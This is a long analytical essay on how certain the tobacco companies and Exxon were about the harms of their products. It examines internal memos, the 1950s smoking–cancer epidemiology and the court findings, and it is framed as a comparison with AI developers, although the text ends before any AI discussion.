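# How certain tobacco companies and Exxon were about the harm they caused, and whether AI developers are in a different position

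## What does it mean to say that a company knew?

Arguments about regulating artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on the histories of the cigarette manufacturers and the oil company Exxon (ExxonMobil since its merger with Mobil in 1999). The cigarette manufacturers denied for decades that smoking caused disease. Exxon studied global warming in its own laboratories and later cast doubt on the science in public. Some critics accuse AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, of similar conduct. A common reply is that the comparison fails because the tobacco companies and Exxon knew that their products did harm, whereas AI developers are genuinely uncertain whether theirs will. On this view, being honestly uncertain is less wrong than hiding what one knows, or not wrong at all.

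Both halves of that contrast depend on the word "knew", which raises four separate questions: what the company is supposed to have known, who in the company believed it, how confident they were, and how their view compared with that of scientists elsewhere.

### Which claim, whose belief, how confident, compared with whom

Whether a harm exists, how large it is, when it will occur and how easily it can be prevented are separate questions. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) read 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the merged company. They recorded each document's position on whether global warming is real and human-caused, whether it is serious, and whether anyone can solve it. Such distinctions matter even within a single document. In 1982 Exxon staff gave a best estimate of about 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming if the carbon dioxide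 in the atmosphere doubled, but in the same document they wrote that there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming". These statements are consistent because the first is a forecast and the second is about temperatures measured so far. Whether Exxon knew in 1982 therefore depends on which of these claims the question is about.

It also matters who in the company knew. A company has no beliefs apart from those of the people in it, and they disagree, change jobs and don't always read each other's memos. This report therefore uses *corporate knowledge* to mean what one may fairly attribute to a company, given who inside it believed what and whom they told. Inside Climate News' *Exxon Confirmed Global Warming Consensus in 1982 with In-House Climate Models* describes two Exxon documents, a report by a summer intern and a primer that a manager sent to fifteen executives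 and managers. The writer's rank does not settle how strong each document is as evidence about the company. The primer looks like much the better evidence, but a vice president had asked for the intern's report, and it circulated for several years. In April 1994 the heads of the seven biggest American tobacco companies swore to Congress that they did not believe cigarettes were addictive or caused cancer. A memo from 1963 is evidence of what its author thought, but it is not enough to show that any of the seven lied three decades later.

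Belief also comes in degrees. A person's *credence* in a claim is how probable they think it is, from 0 to 100%. Few people put such numbers in memos. When the director of an Exxon laboratory wrote in 1981 that it was "distinctly possible" that warming after 2030 would be catastrophic, he may have meant a 10% chance or a 50% chance, and we can't tell which from the phrase. In ordinary speech, "knew" suggests that a person's credence was close to 100%, that the belief was true, and that it rested on good grounds rather than a lucky guess.

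The standard for what a company could have known is *outside science*, meaning what independent researchers had published or agreed on at the same date. Supran and Oreskes applied this standard by counting doubt about whether the world was warming as reasonable in any document up to 1990, and doubt about the human role in warming as reasonable up to 1995. Those are the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, first reached each conclusion. They call the dates conservative because many scientists had reached those conclusions earlier.

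ExxonMobil has said in its defence that its researchers recognised that the science was developing and that their view "mirrored global understanding". If so, that answers the charge that Exxon hid a discovery nobody else had made, but not the charge that it told the public less than its own staff and outside scientists believed.

A different charge concerns the *internal-public gap*, the difference between the confidence people expressed inside a company and the confidence the company expressed in public. After allowing for reasonable doubt, Supran and Oreskes found that 80% of the internal documents they studied acknowledged that warming was real and human-caused, against 12% of the advertisements that Mobil and later ExxonMobil placed on the opinion page of the *New York Times*. The advertisements expressed mainly doubt in 81% of cases. The sample has two weaknesses. The internal documents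 date from 1977 to 1995 and the advertisements from 1989 to 2004, though Supran and Oreskes found the same pattern where the dates overlap. Most of the internal documents also came from Exxon, which was separate from Mobil until 1999, so part of the gap is between two companies' statements rather than between one company's private and public statements.

A company can also mislead the public without anyone in it knowing that harm will come. It does so, for example, if its staff think harm is 30% likely but its advertisements deny the danger outright.

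Once the outcome is known, it is hard to judge fairly what a company knew beforehand. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge a past belief as more certain or better founded than it was because it turned out to be true. Readers of a tobacco memo today know that smoking kills, so they notice its warnings more than its hedges. Nobody can yet read AI developers' papers with that hindsight. This biases the comparison, since the older records look like knowledge partly because of what happened afterwards.

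### Four states of mind

Law and ordinary morality both judge how blameworthy people are by their state of mind, and both can blame people who weren't certain they would cause harm. For example, a landlord might let a flat with an old gas heater of a type that can leak carbon monoxide.

He has *actual knowledge* if an engineer has measured the gas in the bedroom and told him about it before he hands over the keys.

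Suppose instead that he strongly suspects a leak and cancels the engineer's visit so that nobody can later show that he knew. This is *wilful blindness*, which means deliberately avoiding evidence that would confirm what one already thinks is probable. American and English courts often treat it as equivalent to knowledge, because otherwise people could escape liability by refusing to look.

*Recklessness* means going ahead while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk, without being sure that harm will follow. In this version the engineer finds no leak but warns the landlord that the seal is worn, and that about one in ten heaters in this condition leak within the year. The landlord lets the flat without having the heater repaired. He is reckless even though he thinks the chance of a leak is about 10% and sincerely hopes it won't happen. The same risk might be justified if it were midwinter,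 the tenants had no other heating, and he had warned them and fitted an alarm.

*Negligence* requires no awareness. The landlord has never thought about the heater, but any careful landlord would have had an engineer service it.

So a landlord who truthfully says he was uncertain has ruled out only actual knowledge. If the landlord is a company, we must also ask again whose knowledge counts as the company's. If the engineer's warning reached the caretaker but none of the directors, the directors may be merely negligent, but much depends on whether they had arranged things to keep bad news from reaching them.

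### How the papers became public

Most of what outsiders can say about cigarette makers' private beliefs rests on papers the companies never meant to release. The first famous batch came from Merrell Williams, a paralegal. In 1988 a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, hired him to read the files of its client Brown and Williamson, a cigarette company in the British American Tobacco group. According to Cummings and Pollay's *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade*, the review was meant to find material "critical" to the company's risk in lawsuits. *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that Williams smuggled papers out in the lining of his overcoat and under a corset. The firm laid him off in 1992, and he eventually worked with Richard Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer. Scruggs and the state's attorney general flew the papers to Washington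 and gave them to Henry Waxman, the congressman whose subcommittee had just questioned the tobacco executives.

On 12 May 1994 a box of about 4,000 pages reached Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The return address was "Mr Butts", a comic-strip character who encourages children to smoke. Glantz put the box in the university library. Brown and Williamson demanded the documents back and then sued (Weiner, 1996, *The cigarette papers*). On 29 June 1995 the California Supreme Court rejected the company's attempt to suppress them, and the library began posting them online within a day.

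Brown and Williamson had claimed the papers as its property, and Glantz told Weiner that the company's demand had resolved any question about whether they were genuine. This was useful because Williams, the source, had been paid, which bears on his motives. Scruggs bought him a house and a sailboat and gave him $3,000 a month for more than a year.

Lawsuits then made far more papers public. From 1994, state governments sued the cigarette makers for the cost of treating sick smokers, and in American courts each side can demand the other's internal papers through a procedure called discovery. The companies argued that lawyer-client confidentiality protected many of their papers, but courts ruled that they were using this privilege to hide evidence of crime and fraud, according to the World Health Organization. Minnesota's 1998 settlement opened about 33 million pages, by Cummings and Pollay's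 figure, and a settlement with 46 other states later that year required the companies to put their papers online. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the leading companies had broken the racketeering law by misleading the public about the hazards of smoking. As a result, they had to keep releasing litigation papers until 2021, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. The original Brown and Williamson collection held 1,381 documents. *ABC Day One story on tobacco industry documents available here* (Glantz, 2025) reports that the library it grew into held 24 million documents, from several industries, by May 2025.

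The Exxon record is much smaller, and journalists did more than courts to bring it to light. In September 2015 Inside Climate News, a nonprofit newsroom, began publishing the results of an eight-month investigation based on hundreds of pages of internal papers and interviews with former employees. It says it published 39 internal documents. On 2 October ExxonMobil (2015) replied that the reporters had cherry-picked documents, most of which the company itself had made public. Supran and Oreskes credit the journalists with publishing them first. ExxonMobil also posted a set on its own website and challenged readers to "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind." Supran and Oreskes took up the challenge in a study that covers 32 internal documents, 22 of which ExxonMobil had offered itself.

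### What leaks and lawsuits select for

These documents are not a random sample. The law firm assigned Williams to look for dangerous documents, and he copied what he thought the public should see. At the Minnesota trial, the state's lawyers used only about 2,000 documents, which the WHO describes as "some of the most potent ones". At each step, someone chose frank admissions over dull memos in which colleagues may have disagreed. Such a record can establish who wrote what and when, but it is a poor guide to how common those views were among colleagues.

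Quotations can also leave out context. The best-known line in the Brown and Williamson papers is a 1963 statement by Addison Yeaman, the company's chief lawyer, that nicotine is addictive. Soon after it, Yeaman lists diseases, beginning with lung cancer. Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, a web page from the American television documentary series, comments that he "admits that cigarettes cause lung cancer". But Yeaman introduced the list with the words "we will assume the Surgeon General's committee to say", and after it he wrote "We challenge those charges". He was setting out what he expected a coming government report to allege. The list alone does not prove that he believed the charges. He may well have, and elsewhere in the memo he rated the odds of clearing tobacco as poor.

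An accuser can mislead readers by quoting only the warming estimate from the 1982 Exxon paper, as can a defender by quoting only its discussion of missing evidence. ExxonMobil, which has complained of statements being taken out of context, is therefore right that they should be read in context. Whether the 2015 reporting took them out of context depends on what else is in the documents.

Selection also works in the companies' favour. Minnesota's evidence included a handwritten list of precautions for hiding papers in Cologne and destroying telexes. Multinational Monitor's *I. Meet the Tobacco Papers* reprints it, along with advice on memo writing from a 1984 newsletter of the cigarette company R. J. Reynolds. Staff might think a memo harmless because it was only exploratory, the newsletter's author warned, but "It is still your thought and thus assumed to be the Company's intent." Once lawyers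 had taught employees to write with a future jury in mind, the lack of an admission in a memo was only weak evidence that its writer had doubts. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents, acknowledges that researchers still cannot see papers that companies have withheld as privileged. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* says its findings are probably conservative because the industry has a history of destroying documents.

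When people stop writing down what they think, researchers infer it from what they did. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced a series of medical-journal articles on the Brown and Williamson papers, does this with the company lawyers who steered scientists away from certain lines of research. It argues that a company unconvinced by the case against smoking would have had no reason to fear the results. That is a good argument that the company didn't think the chance that smoking caused cancer was near zero, but it falls well short of showing that the company was certain. A company that thought the chance was even, with lawsuits already under way, would also have wanted its scientists to leave the question alone. Taken by itself, the lawyers' conduct fits a company that was avoiding finding out at least as well as one that already knew.

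## How sure were cigarette makers that smoking caused cancer, and was "not proven" an honest reply?

Between 1953 and 1962, several cigarette company scientists wrote down what they thought about smoking and cancer. Their words are better evidence of what people inside the companies believed than the lawyers' conduct is. The companies' usual reply is that nobody had proved at the time that smoking caused cancer. Whether that was honest depends on the date, because the outside evidence grew quickly after 1950 and opinion inside the companies changed with it.

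### From the first studies to the Frank Statement

In 1950 an American team and a British team each published a large case-control study, a type of study that compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found far more heavy smokers among American men with lung cancer than among other hospital patients. In London, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill questioned 649 men with lung cancer and 649 men in hospital for other reasons. Only 2 of the cancer patients had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. Doll and Hill concluded that the association between smoking and lung cancer was real. In 1953 a panel of statisticians at the British health ministry checked their fuller 1952 study and agreed. According to *Chronology of External Events* (1994), a timeline among the industry papers at UCSF, the panel also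 found a "strong presumption" that smoking was a cause, though the ministry did not publish the panel's report.

Later in 1953, Wynder, Graham and a colleague reported that 44% of the mice whose skin they had painted with cigarette tar developed cancer, according to the Cancer Research Institute's *Smoke Screens*. The surgeon Alton Ochsner, quoted in Time's *Medicine* (1953), said this proved "beyond any doubt" that tobacco tar contains an agent that produces cancer. A sceptic could accept this claim about tar and still ask whether smoke causes cancer in human lungs as tar does on mouse skin. Ochsner himself thought smoking might be harmless if someone could extract the agent.

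Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, had surveyed the cancer literature for the company that February, before the mouse results came out. He wrote that clinical studies "tend to confirm" a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. He called the animal tests inconclusive, but thought they indicated the "probable presence" of carcinogens (substances that cause cancer) in tobacco. He leaned towards believing that smoking caused cancer but wasn't sure, which was roughly the British panel's view that year. Teague was on the research staff, and it is less clear how far up the company his survey went.

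The mouse experiment frightened smokers and investors. The chief executives of six leading cigarette makers met in December 1953 to agree on a response (Los Angeles Times, 1994), and they hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. Its staff interviewed the companies' research directors and noted that one had said it would be wonderful to be first with a "cancer-free cigarette". The remark suggests that he took the charge seriously, although he may have been thinking mainly of sales.

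On 4 January 1954 most of the big manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and that they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They promised to pay for research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

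In January 1954, "no proof" was a defensible account of the science. Britain's health minister was still saying something close to it in May 1956, when he told the House of Commons that two cancer-causing agents had been found in tobacco smoke but that a direct role for them in lung cancer "has not been proved", according to the BBC's *Minister rejects anti-smoking lobby*. The companies' sentence about what they believed is harder to defend, because at least one of their scientists, Teague, leaned the other way. But Teague was a chemist, and it is much harder to establish what the presidents and chairmen who signed the statement privately thought in 1954.

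### The British doctors and the official bodies

A case-control study relies on the memories of people who are already ill. Doll and Hill therefore began a cohort study, in which researchers first record people's habits and then track what they die of. In October 1951 they wrote to Britain's doctors, and about 40,000 replied. By 1956 the heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at about twenty times the rate of the non-smokers. Doctors who had quit smoking had lower death rates than those who continued, and the difference was larger the longer ago they had quit.

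The Medical Research Council, which distributes British government money for medical science, concluded in June 1957 that the "most reasonable interpretation" of the evidence was "direct cause and effect". Britain's big tobacco companies replied almost at once that there was no proof, and that statistics could only suggest what to investigate further.

A month later the American Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, declared that excessive smoking was "one of the causative factors" in lung cancer. That July, in the U.S. News & World Report interview *The Truth About Smoking and Cancer* (1957), the director of the National Cancer Institute put a heavy smoker's lifetime risk of lung cancer at about one in ten. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, published in November 1959, Burney named smoking as the principal factor in the increase of the disease. The lung cancer death rate among white American men had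 risen from 3.8 per 100,000 in 1930 to 31.0 in 1956.

### Could a hidden cause explain the link?

Two eminent statisticians were not persuaded. Ronald Fisher, who had invented many of the methods that the epidemiologists used, argued in 1957 and 1958 that smoking and lung cancer might be correlated because some people inherit both a desire to smoke and a tendency to develop the disease. He offered some evidence for the first half of this idea. Among 51 pairs of identical twins in Germany, 12 differed clearly in their smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs, which suggested that genes influence who smokes. Fisher also noticed that in Doll and Hill's 1950 data, the lung cancer patients were slightly less likely than the other patients to say that they inhaled, the reverse of what one would expect if smoke were the cause.

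Fisher was a paid consultant to the British manufacturers. The payment is a reason to check his arguments carefully, and epidemiologists did check them.

Joseph Berkson of the Mayo Clinic showed in 1946 that studies of hospital patients can produce associations that don't exist outside the hospital, because people with two conditions are more likely to be admitted than people with one. He also doubted the cohort studies of smoking, because volunteers may be unusually healthy, and healthy smokers may volunteer at a different rate from healthy non-smokers. He argued that when one habit is associated with higher death rates from so many unrelated diseases, one should suspect either a flaw in the study or a general difference between smokers and non-smokers.

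Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the National Institutes of Health, and five colleagues (Wynder among them) replied in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* in 1959. In an appendix they worked out how strong a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that some inherited trait causes lung cancer and is commoner among smokers. Let *p₁* be the share of smokers who have the trait, *p₀* the share of non-smokers who have it, and *k* the number of times by which it multiplies a person's risk. Smokers will then appear to run *R* times the risk of non-smokers, where

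*R* = [1 + *p₁*(*k* − 1)] / [1 + *p₀*(*k* − 1)].

*R* never exceeds either *k* or *p₁*/*p₀*. Smokers in the studies had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. A trait that accounted for all of this difference would therefore have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers and multiply the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold.

To see how demanding this is, take 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers. Suppose that lung cancer kills 1 in 1,000 people without the trait and 20 in 1,000 people with it, and that 10% of non-smokers have it. Among the non-smokers there will be 20 deaths in the 1,000 people with the trait and 9 in the other 9,000, which makes 29. The number of deaths among smokers depends on how many of them have it:

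| Share of smokers with the trait | Lung cancer deaths per 10,000 smokers | Apparent risk compared with non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1.0 times |
| 30% | 67 | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 105 | 3.6 times |
| 100% | 200 | 6.9 times |

Even if every smoker had the trait, smokers' risk of lung cancer would be less than nine times that of non-smokers. If the trait were so dangerous that nobody without it ever got lung cancer, 90% of smokers would still need to have it if 10% of non-smokers did. The heaviest smokers have twenty times the risk, which no such trait could explain unless fewer than 5% of non-smokers had it.

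This doesn't prove that smoking causes cancer, because a trait that fits the figures is mathematically possible. But Fisher's twin data showed only that genes had some influence on smoking, and nobody had found a gene, hormone or temperament that came close to the required strength. The trait would also have to be more common in heavy smokers than in light ones, and less common in people who had quit. An inherited trait also couldn't easily explain an eightfold rise in lung cancer deaths within a generation, though some of that rise may have come from better diagnosis.

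Berkson's point about selection was reasonable when he made it. But if healthy volunteers had produced the result, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have shrunk as people fell ill over the years, and in the largest American cohort it was still large after 44 months. It was also less puzzling than he thought that smoking was linked to so many diseases, because smoke is a mixture of many substances, which may do different kinds of damage. Doll and Hill had also found no association with cancers outside the lung. Other case-control studies had found the opposite of what Fisher noticed about inhaling. By the end of 1959 the sceptics' alternative was still possible, but it required a very strong cause that nobody had observed.

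### What company scientists wrote from 1958 to 1962

In the spring of 1958 three scientists from the British tobacco industry, H. R. Bentley, D. G. I. Felton and W. W. Reid, toured laboratories in the United States and Canada. They reported to the Tobacco Manufacturers' Standing Committee, the British companies' joint research body, that with one exception the people they met believed smoking causes lung cancer, if causation means "any chain of events which leads finally to lung cancer" with smoking as "an indispensable link". They wrote that in the United States only Berkson still seemed prepared to doubt the statistics, and that they had found nobody who thought his reasoning sound.

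The definition is hedged, because it allows for indirect routes, such as smoke damaging the lung so that something else can start a tumour. The three scientists were also recording other people's opinions rather than their own. But the manufacturers had sent them to find out what American experts thought, and in 1958 they told the manufacturers' committee that those experts were close to unanimous.

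In March 1961 the consulting firm Arthur D. Little wrote a confidential review for Liggett and Myers, the one large American cigarette manufacturer that had not joined the Frank Statement. *L&M – A Perspective Review* listed the biologically active materials in cigarette tobacco as "cancer causing", "cancer promoting", "poisonous", and "stimulating, pleasurable, and flavorful". The review was about what to do next, and its writer complained that two ways the harmful products might form had been known "for several years--so what?"

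*Alternatives to Cancer* reproduces a July memo on what William Dunn, a psychologist at Philip Morris, called the defensive health area. Writing to his colleague A. Bavley, Dunn wanted plans ready, including a reserve advertising campaign warning smokers against excess, in case of a "conclusive determination (apparent or real)" that smoking caused disease. That wording suggests he thought the question was open. But elsewhere in the memo, according to SourceWatch's *Defensive Health Strategy*, he wrote of the "lethality of the residual tars", which sounds much surer.

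The most important of the Philip Morris papers, by research director Helmut Wakeham, went to the company's research and development committee on 15 November 1961. Kluger quotes it at length in *Ashes to Ashes*, a history of the industry. Wakeham reported that his laboratory had confirmed that smoke contained at least traces of 42 compounds that scientists had identified as carcinogens. He wrote that present evidence "suggests that smoking has a stronger tumor-promoting than tumor-initiating effect", meaning that smoke might encourage cancers that something else had started. He proposed research to develop a "medically acceptable" cigarette, and thought that lowering the general level of carcinogens would take seven to ten years. He concluded that such a cigarette "may be possible" with time, money and "unfaltering determination".

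When the memo came out at a trial in the 1980s, Philip Morris's lawyers replied that nothing in it showed that Wakeham believed these animal carcinogens caused cancer in people. Kluger asks why, in that case, he wanted a major programme to remove them. The lawyers have a point about the list, since a trace of something that gives mice tumours may not harm a smoker. And a careful research director might want to remove a suspected carcinogen even if he thought it was probably harmless, particularly when customers were worried. But Wakeham also wrote that smoking itself had a tumour-promoting effect. In 1963, when senior management asked him where the next attack would come from, he warned that the theory of cancer promotion "will be hard to contest". He thought emphysema and bronchitis might eventually bring the industry more trouble than lung cancer.

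Of these, Alan Rodgman, a chemist at Reynolds, came closest to saying that the case was made. In September 1962 he wrote that the evidence that cigarette smoke was a health hazard was "overwhelming" and the evidence against this was "scant". He did not claim to know the mechanism. He spent much of the memo, excerpted in SourceWatch's *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem*, arguing that the company should let its own research department do biological work. The industry had given about five million dollars to outside scientists through its research committee, and those scientists had already reported tumours in animals and carcinogens in smoke. He argued that Reynolds staff could hardly find anything worse. He was writing to persuade his employer, but it is uncertain who above him read the memo.

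Rodgman also saw the problem with the industry's plea. He wrote that Reynolds chemists had studied the composition of smoke in detail and published some of their findings. Much of the rest remained unpublished because it concerned carcinogens or compounds that helped carcinogens to act. He asked whether a company that pleads "Not guilty" or "Not proven" could justify withholding data on the grounds that they might hurt its business. A company that says "not proven" is describing the state of the evidence, so it misleads people if it withholds some of that evidence.

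None of these writers stated a probability. Teague's wording in 1953 suggests he was perhaps 50 to 80% sure that smoking caused lung cancer. Rodgman's suggests at least 90%, and Wakeham's somewhere in between. Wakeham may have thought it more useful to ask which compounds to remove than whether smoking caused cancer.

### What the companies told the public

The industry's public tone changed much less. In 1958 Rothmans, which was trying to break into the Canadian market with a filter cigarette, spoke openly about tar and lung cancer. The industry's research committee responded that scientific evidence "simply does not support the theory" that anything in cigarette smoke was "known to cause human lung cancer", according to Time's *Tobacco*. Rothmans' motives were commercial, but it showed that a manufacturer could discuss the risk and go on selling cigarettes.

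These statements depended on qualifiers such as "known" and "human." In 1960 Clarence Little, the committee's scientific director, argued publicly in *A Brief Review* that the charge rested on a statistical association, that nobody could be sure how much lung cancer was really increasing, and that researchers had found no human carcinogens in tobacco smoke. A year later Wakeham counted 42 carcinogens. Both statements could be true, because Wakeham's compounds had produced cancer in animals and Little had referred only to human carcinogens. But a smoker who read Little would not have known that a list like Wakeham's was possible.

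Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, often attended Wakeham's seminars on technical matters, including health. In 1962 he told shareholders that there was "no clinical proof to support the theory" that smoking causes lung cancer. A year later he said he thought cigarettes would eventually be exonerated. He may have meant it, since executives have strong reasons to believe what suits them, and one of his marketing managers told a reporter that people at the company generally expected the same.

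Another statement from Philip Morris is much harder to excuse. In September 1963 *Business Week* quoted an unnamed company official as saying that if someone identified a cancer-causing element in smoke, "we could remove it by the day after". Wakeham had told the research committee that it would take seven to ten years, and that flavour and carcinogens often came from the same classes of compound. Even if everyone at Philip Morris sincerely doubted that smoking caused cancer, the official's public claim about how easily the company could prevent the harm was very different from what Wakeham had said internally.

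The most quoted line in the archive, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 marketing proposal at Brown and Williamson, often attributed to the vice president John Burgard. The author called doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and of establishing a controversy. He wrote that doubt was also the limit of the product, because the company had no information to support a claim that cigarettes were good for health. The memo shows that he wanted to produce doubt because it helped to sell cigarettes, and that he was planning this five years after the Surgeon General's committee had reported. Critics also read it as a confession that the company knew the truth and sold confusion, but the author may have believed that the science was unsettled. He wrote, "Within the business we recognize that a controversy exists," and hoped that a public controversy would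 give the company a chance to put across the "real facts".

### The 1964 report

That committee published *Smoking and Health* on 11 January 1964. The tobacco industry had been able to object to candidates before the government appointed the ten members. They reviewed the whole literature, including seven cohort studies, and concluded that cigarette smoking is causally related to lung cancer in men and that its effect far outweighs that of all other factors. The evidence on women was thinner but pointed the same way. They put the average male smoker's risk at nine or ten times a non-smoker's, and a heavy smoker's at twenty times or more. They based the causal conclusion on more than statistics, also considering whether the results were consistent between studies, how strong the association was, whether smoking came before the disease, and whether the findings fitted what biologists knew.

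The foreword acknowledged that few medical questions had "created more scientific debate". But British authorities had reached the same conclusion earlier. In March 1962, the Royal College of Physicians called cigarettes the most likely cause of the worldwide rise in lung cancer deaths. A peer read the passage to the House of Lords, and it is recorded in Hansard under *Smoking and Health*. An Atlantic Monthly article on the College's report listed health authorities that already regarded the relationship as established, including the World Health Organization and authorities in Britain, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands.

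Wakeham responded on 18 February with a memo telling his superiors that the industry "must come forward with evidence" that its products, "present and prospective, are not harmful". Mother Jones' *1964 The scientist and the lawyer* (1996) quotes the memo alongside the *New York Times*' view that the committee had dealt the industry's "rear-guard action" a severe blow. Four years later Wakeham was still asking for biological research at Philip Morris. He alluded to a rumoured "gentleman's agreement" that the American companies would not do such work in their own laboratories, according to SourceWatch's *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development*. If the agreement existed, it is evidence of wilful blindness and would help explain why company files contain fewer experiments than one might expect.

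### "Everyone knew, but nobody had proved it"

Sick smokers sued the manufacturers for decades and lost, partly because defence lawyers could tell jurors that everybody had always known smoking was risky. As late as 1992, no tobacco company had ever paid a claim to a former smoker (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Walter Cofer, a lawyer for Philip Morris, doubted that many jurors would believe smokers had been deceived into thinking smoking was risk-free. In the same cases, the companies denied that anyone had proved smoking was the cause. The historian Robert Proctor combined the two defences in the title of his 2006 article on historians who testified for the industry, "Everyone knew but no one had proof".

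It is logically consistent to say that everyone knew smoking was dangerous and that the danger was not proven. People can suspect a danger that scientists have not confirmed, and Americans called cigarettes "coffin nails" long before 1950. But a company that makes both claims has to hold that the evidence was strong enough for ordinary smokers to act on, yet too weak for the manufacturer to admit the danger. Public awareness also doesn't excuse the attempt to make people doubt what they knew. In a 1969 Brown and Williamson proposal, the writer said that the public already thought cigarettes were harmful and set out a plan to make people less sure.

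The headings of Judge Kessler's opinion in the government's racketeering case, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), show that she accepted part of the "not proven" defence. She found that the evidence of serious harm grew between 1953 and 1964 although "no consensus had yet been reached". The consensus came with the Surgeon General's report in 1964. But she also found that the companies had recognised the growing evidence internally before then, and that in the 1950s they had begun a joint campaign to deny a link between smoking and disease that their own documents acknowledged.

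These findings are consistent because a link is a weaker claim than a proven cause. In 1955 the companies were entitled to say that scientists had not agreed on causation, but not that there was nothing to disagree about. Elsewhere, in passages collected in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. District Judge Gladys Kessler's Final Opinion*, Kessler wrote more broadly that the defendants had known many of the facts about smoking's harms "for at least 50 years or more", or since about 1956. It is hard to see how a company could fully know in 1956 something on which scientists reached a consensus only in 1964. "Strong suspicion" would better describe what the documents from those years contain.

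The companies appealed, arguing that she had adopted the government's proposed findings almost word for word and had punished them for decades-old statements in a scientific debate, which the constitutional protection of free speech should cover. They also objected that she had combined what different employees knew to establish a company's state of mind. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the appeals court didn't need to decide whether knowledge can be combined in this way, because it held that the evidence allowed her to infer that the senior people responsible for the statements intended to defraud. It upheld liability for every defendant except two industry bodies, one of them the successor to the research committee of 1954, and sent back four points in her order (Tobacco Control Laws' summary of the appeal, 2009). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case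 in 2010.

As is usual on appeal, the judges asked whether Kessler's findings of fact were clearly wrong and did not weigh fifty years of memos again themselves. Their ruling therefore adds legal authority to her reading of the documents but not much independent historical support.

### How real was the scientific dispute?

Historians disagree about how seriously to take the doubts of the 1950s. In *Golden Holocaust* (2011) and a 2012 article, Proctor argues that population studies, animal experiments, the pathology of smokers' lungs and the chemistry of smoke had all converged by the 1950s on the conclusion that smoking caused cancer, and that the companies largely manufactured the remaining controversy. Colin Talley, Howard Kushner and Claire Sterk, in *Lung Cancer, Chronic Disease Epidemiology, and Medicine, 1948–1964* (2004), find that there was a real dispute. Many doctors had learned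 to look for causes in the laboratory, as researchers had done with germs. To accept the findings of chronic disease epidemiology, then a young field, they had to infer a cause from comparisons between groups, even though most smokers never got lung cancer and some non-smokers did.

Proctor reports that in 1960 only a third of American doctors thought the case against cigarettes had been established, and he takes this as a measure of how well the industry's propaganda worked. The figure could equally reflect the caution that Talley and his colleagues describe, and doctors who smoked had their own reasons to resist the evidence. Allan Brandt, a historian of medicine who testified for the government against the companies, accused the industry of manufacturing controversy. Under cross-examination he acknowledged that some scientists in the 1950s still wanted laboratory evidence in addition to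 the epidemiology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link*.

Different accounts fit different parts of the decade. Fisher and Berkson raised objections that deserved an answer, and even health ministries hesitated until 1957. After Cornfield and his colleagues had answered those objections, the industry paid to keep them before the public. We cannot know what doctors in 1960 would have thought without that campaign.

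"Not proven" was a fair description of the science in 1954, but it became increasingly one-sided after the official statements of 1957. By the end of 1959, the companies could not honestly say it without adding that the main health authorities in Britain and America thought smoking was a cause of cancer. After 11 January 1964 it was no longer a fair description at all, although a few scientists still dissented and the companies kept using it for more than thirty years.

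As a description of what the companies themselves thought, "not proven" became inaccurate earlier, and at different times for different companies. The British manufacturers had the tour report in 1958. Philip Morris's research committee had Wakeham's paper in 1961, and a chemist at Reynolds called the evidence overwhelming in 1962. Brown and Williamson had Yeaman's gloomy memo in 1963. None of this shows that any particular president was certain, but it does mean that when these companies told smokers the case was unproven, they left out that some of their own scientists thought smoking probably caused cancer.

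## What did the 1963 Yeaman memo show about nicotine?

Addison Yeaman's memo of 17 July 1963 is the best-known evidence that a cigarette company knew nicotine was addictive long before the American government said so. Yeaman was Brown and Williamson's chief lawyer, and he was planning for the Surgeon General's report, which came out six months later. SourceWatch's *Moreover, nicotine is addictive* gives the memo's title as "Implications of Battelle Hippo I & II and the Griffith Filter". Hippo was a programme of nicotine research that the parent company, British American Tobacco (BAT), had bought from the Battelle laboratory in Geneva. Robert Griffith, a Brown and Williamson researcher, developed the filter. Yeaman hoped the company could use the research and the filter to sell a much less dangerous cigarette that still contained nicotine.

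### What Yeaman asserted and what he expected others to say

Yeaman copied into the memo a passage in which the Battelle scientists compared nicotine favourably with tranquillisers. He then added in his own words, "Moreover, nicotine is addictive," and wrote that the company was therefore "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". He didn't hedge this or argue for it. The list of diseases that follows sets out the charges he expected from the Surgeon General's committee, but Frontline took the list for his own admission.

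Yeaman's reply, "We challenge those charges", is equally poor evidence that he disbelieved them, because he was sketching what the company might tell the public once the report was out. In the same sentence he credits the industry with a "new Tobacco Research Foundation", which he was only proposing, and he goes on to offer smokers a "triple, or quadruple or quintuple filter". The challenge is part of this sales pitch, and he may not have believed it.

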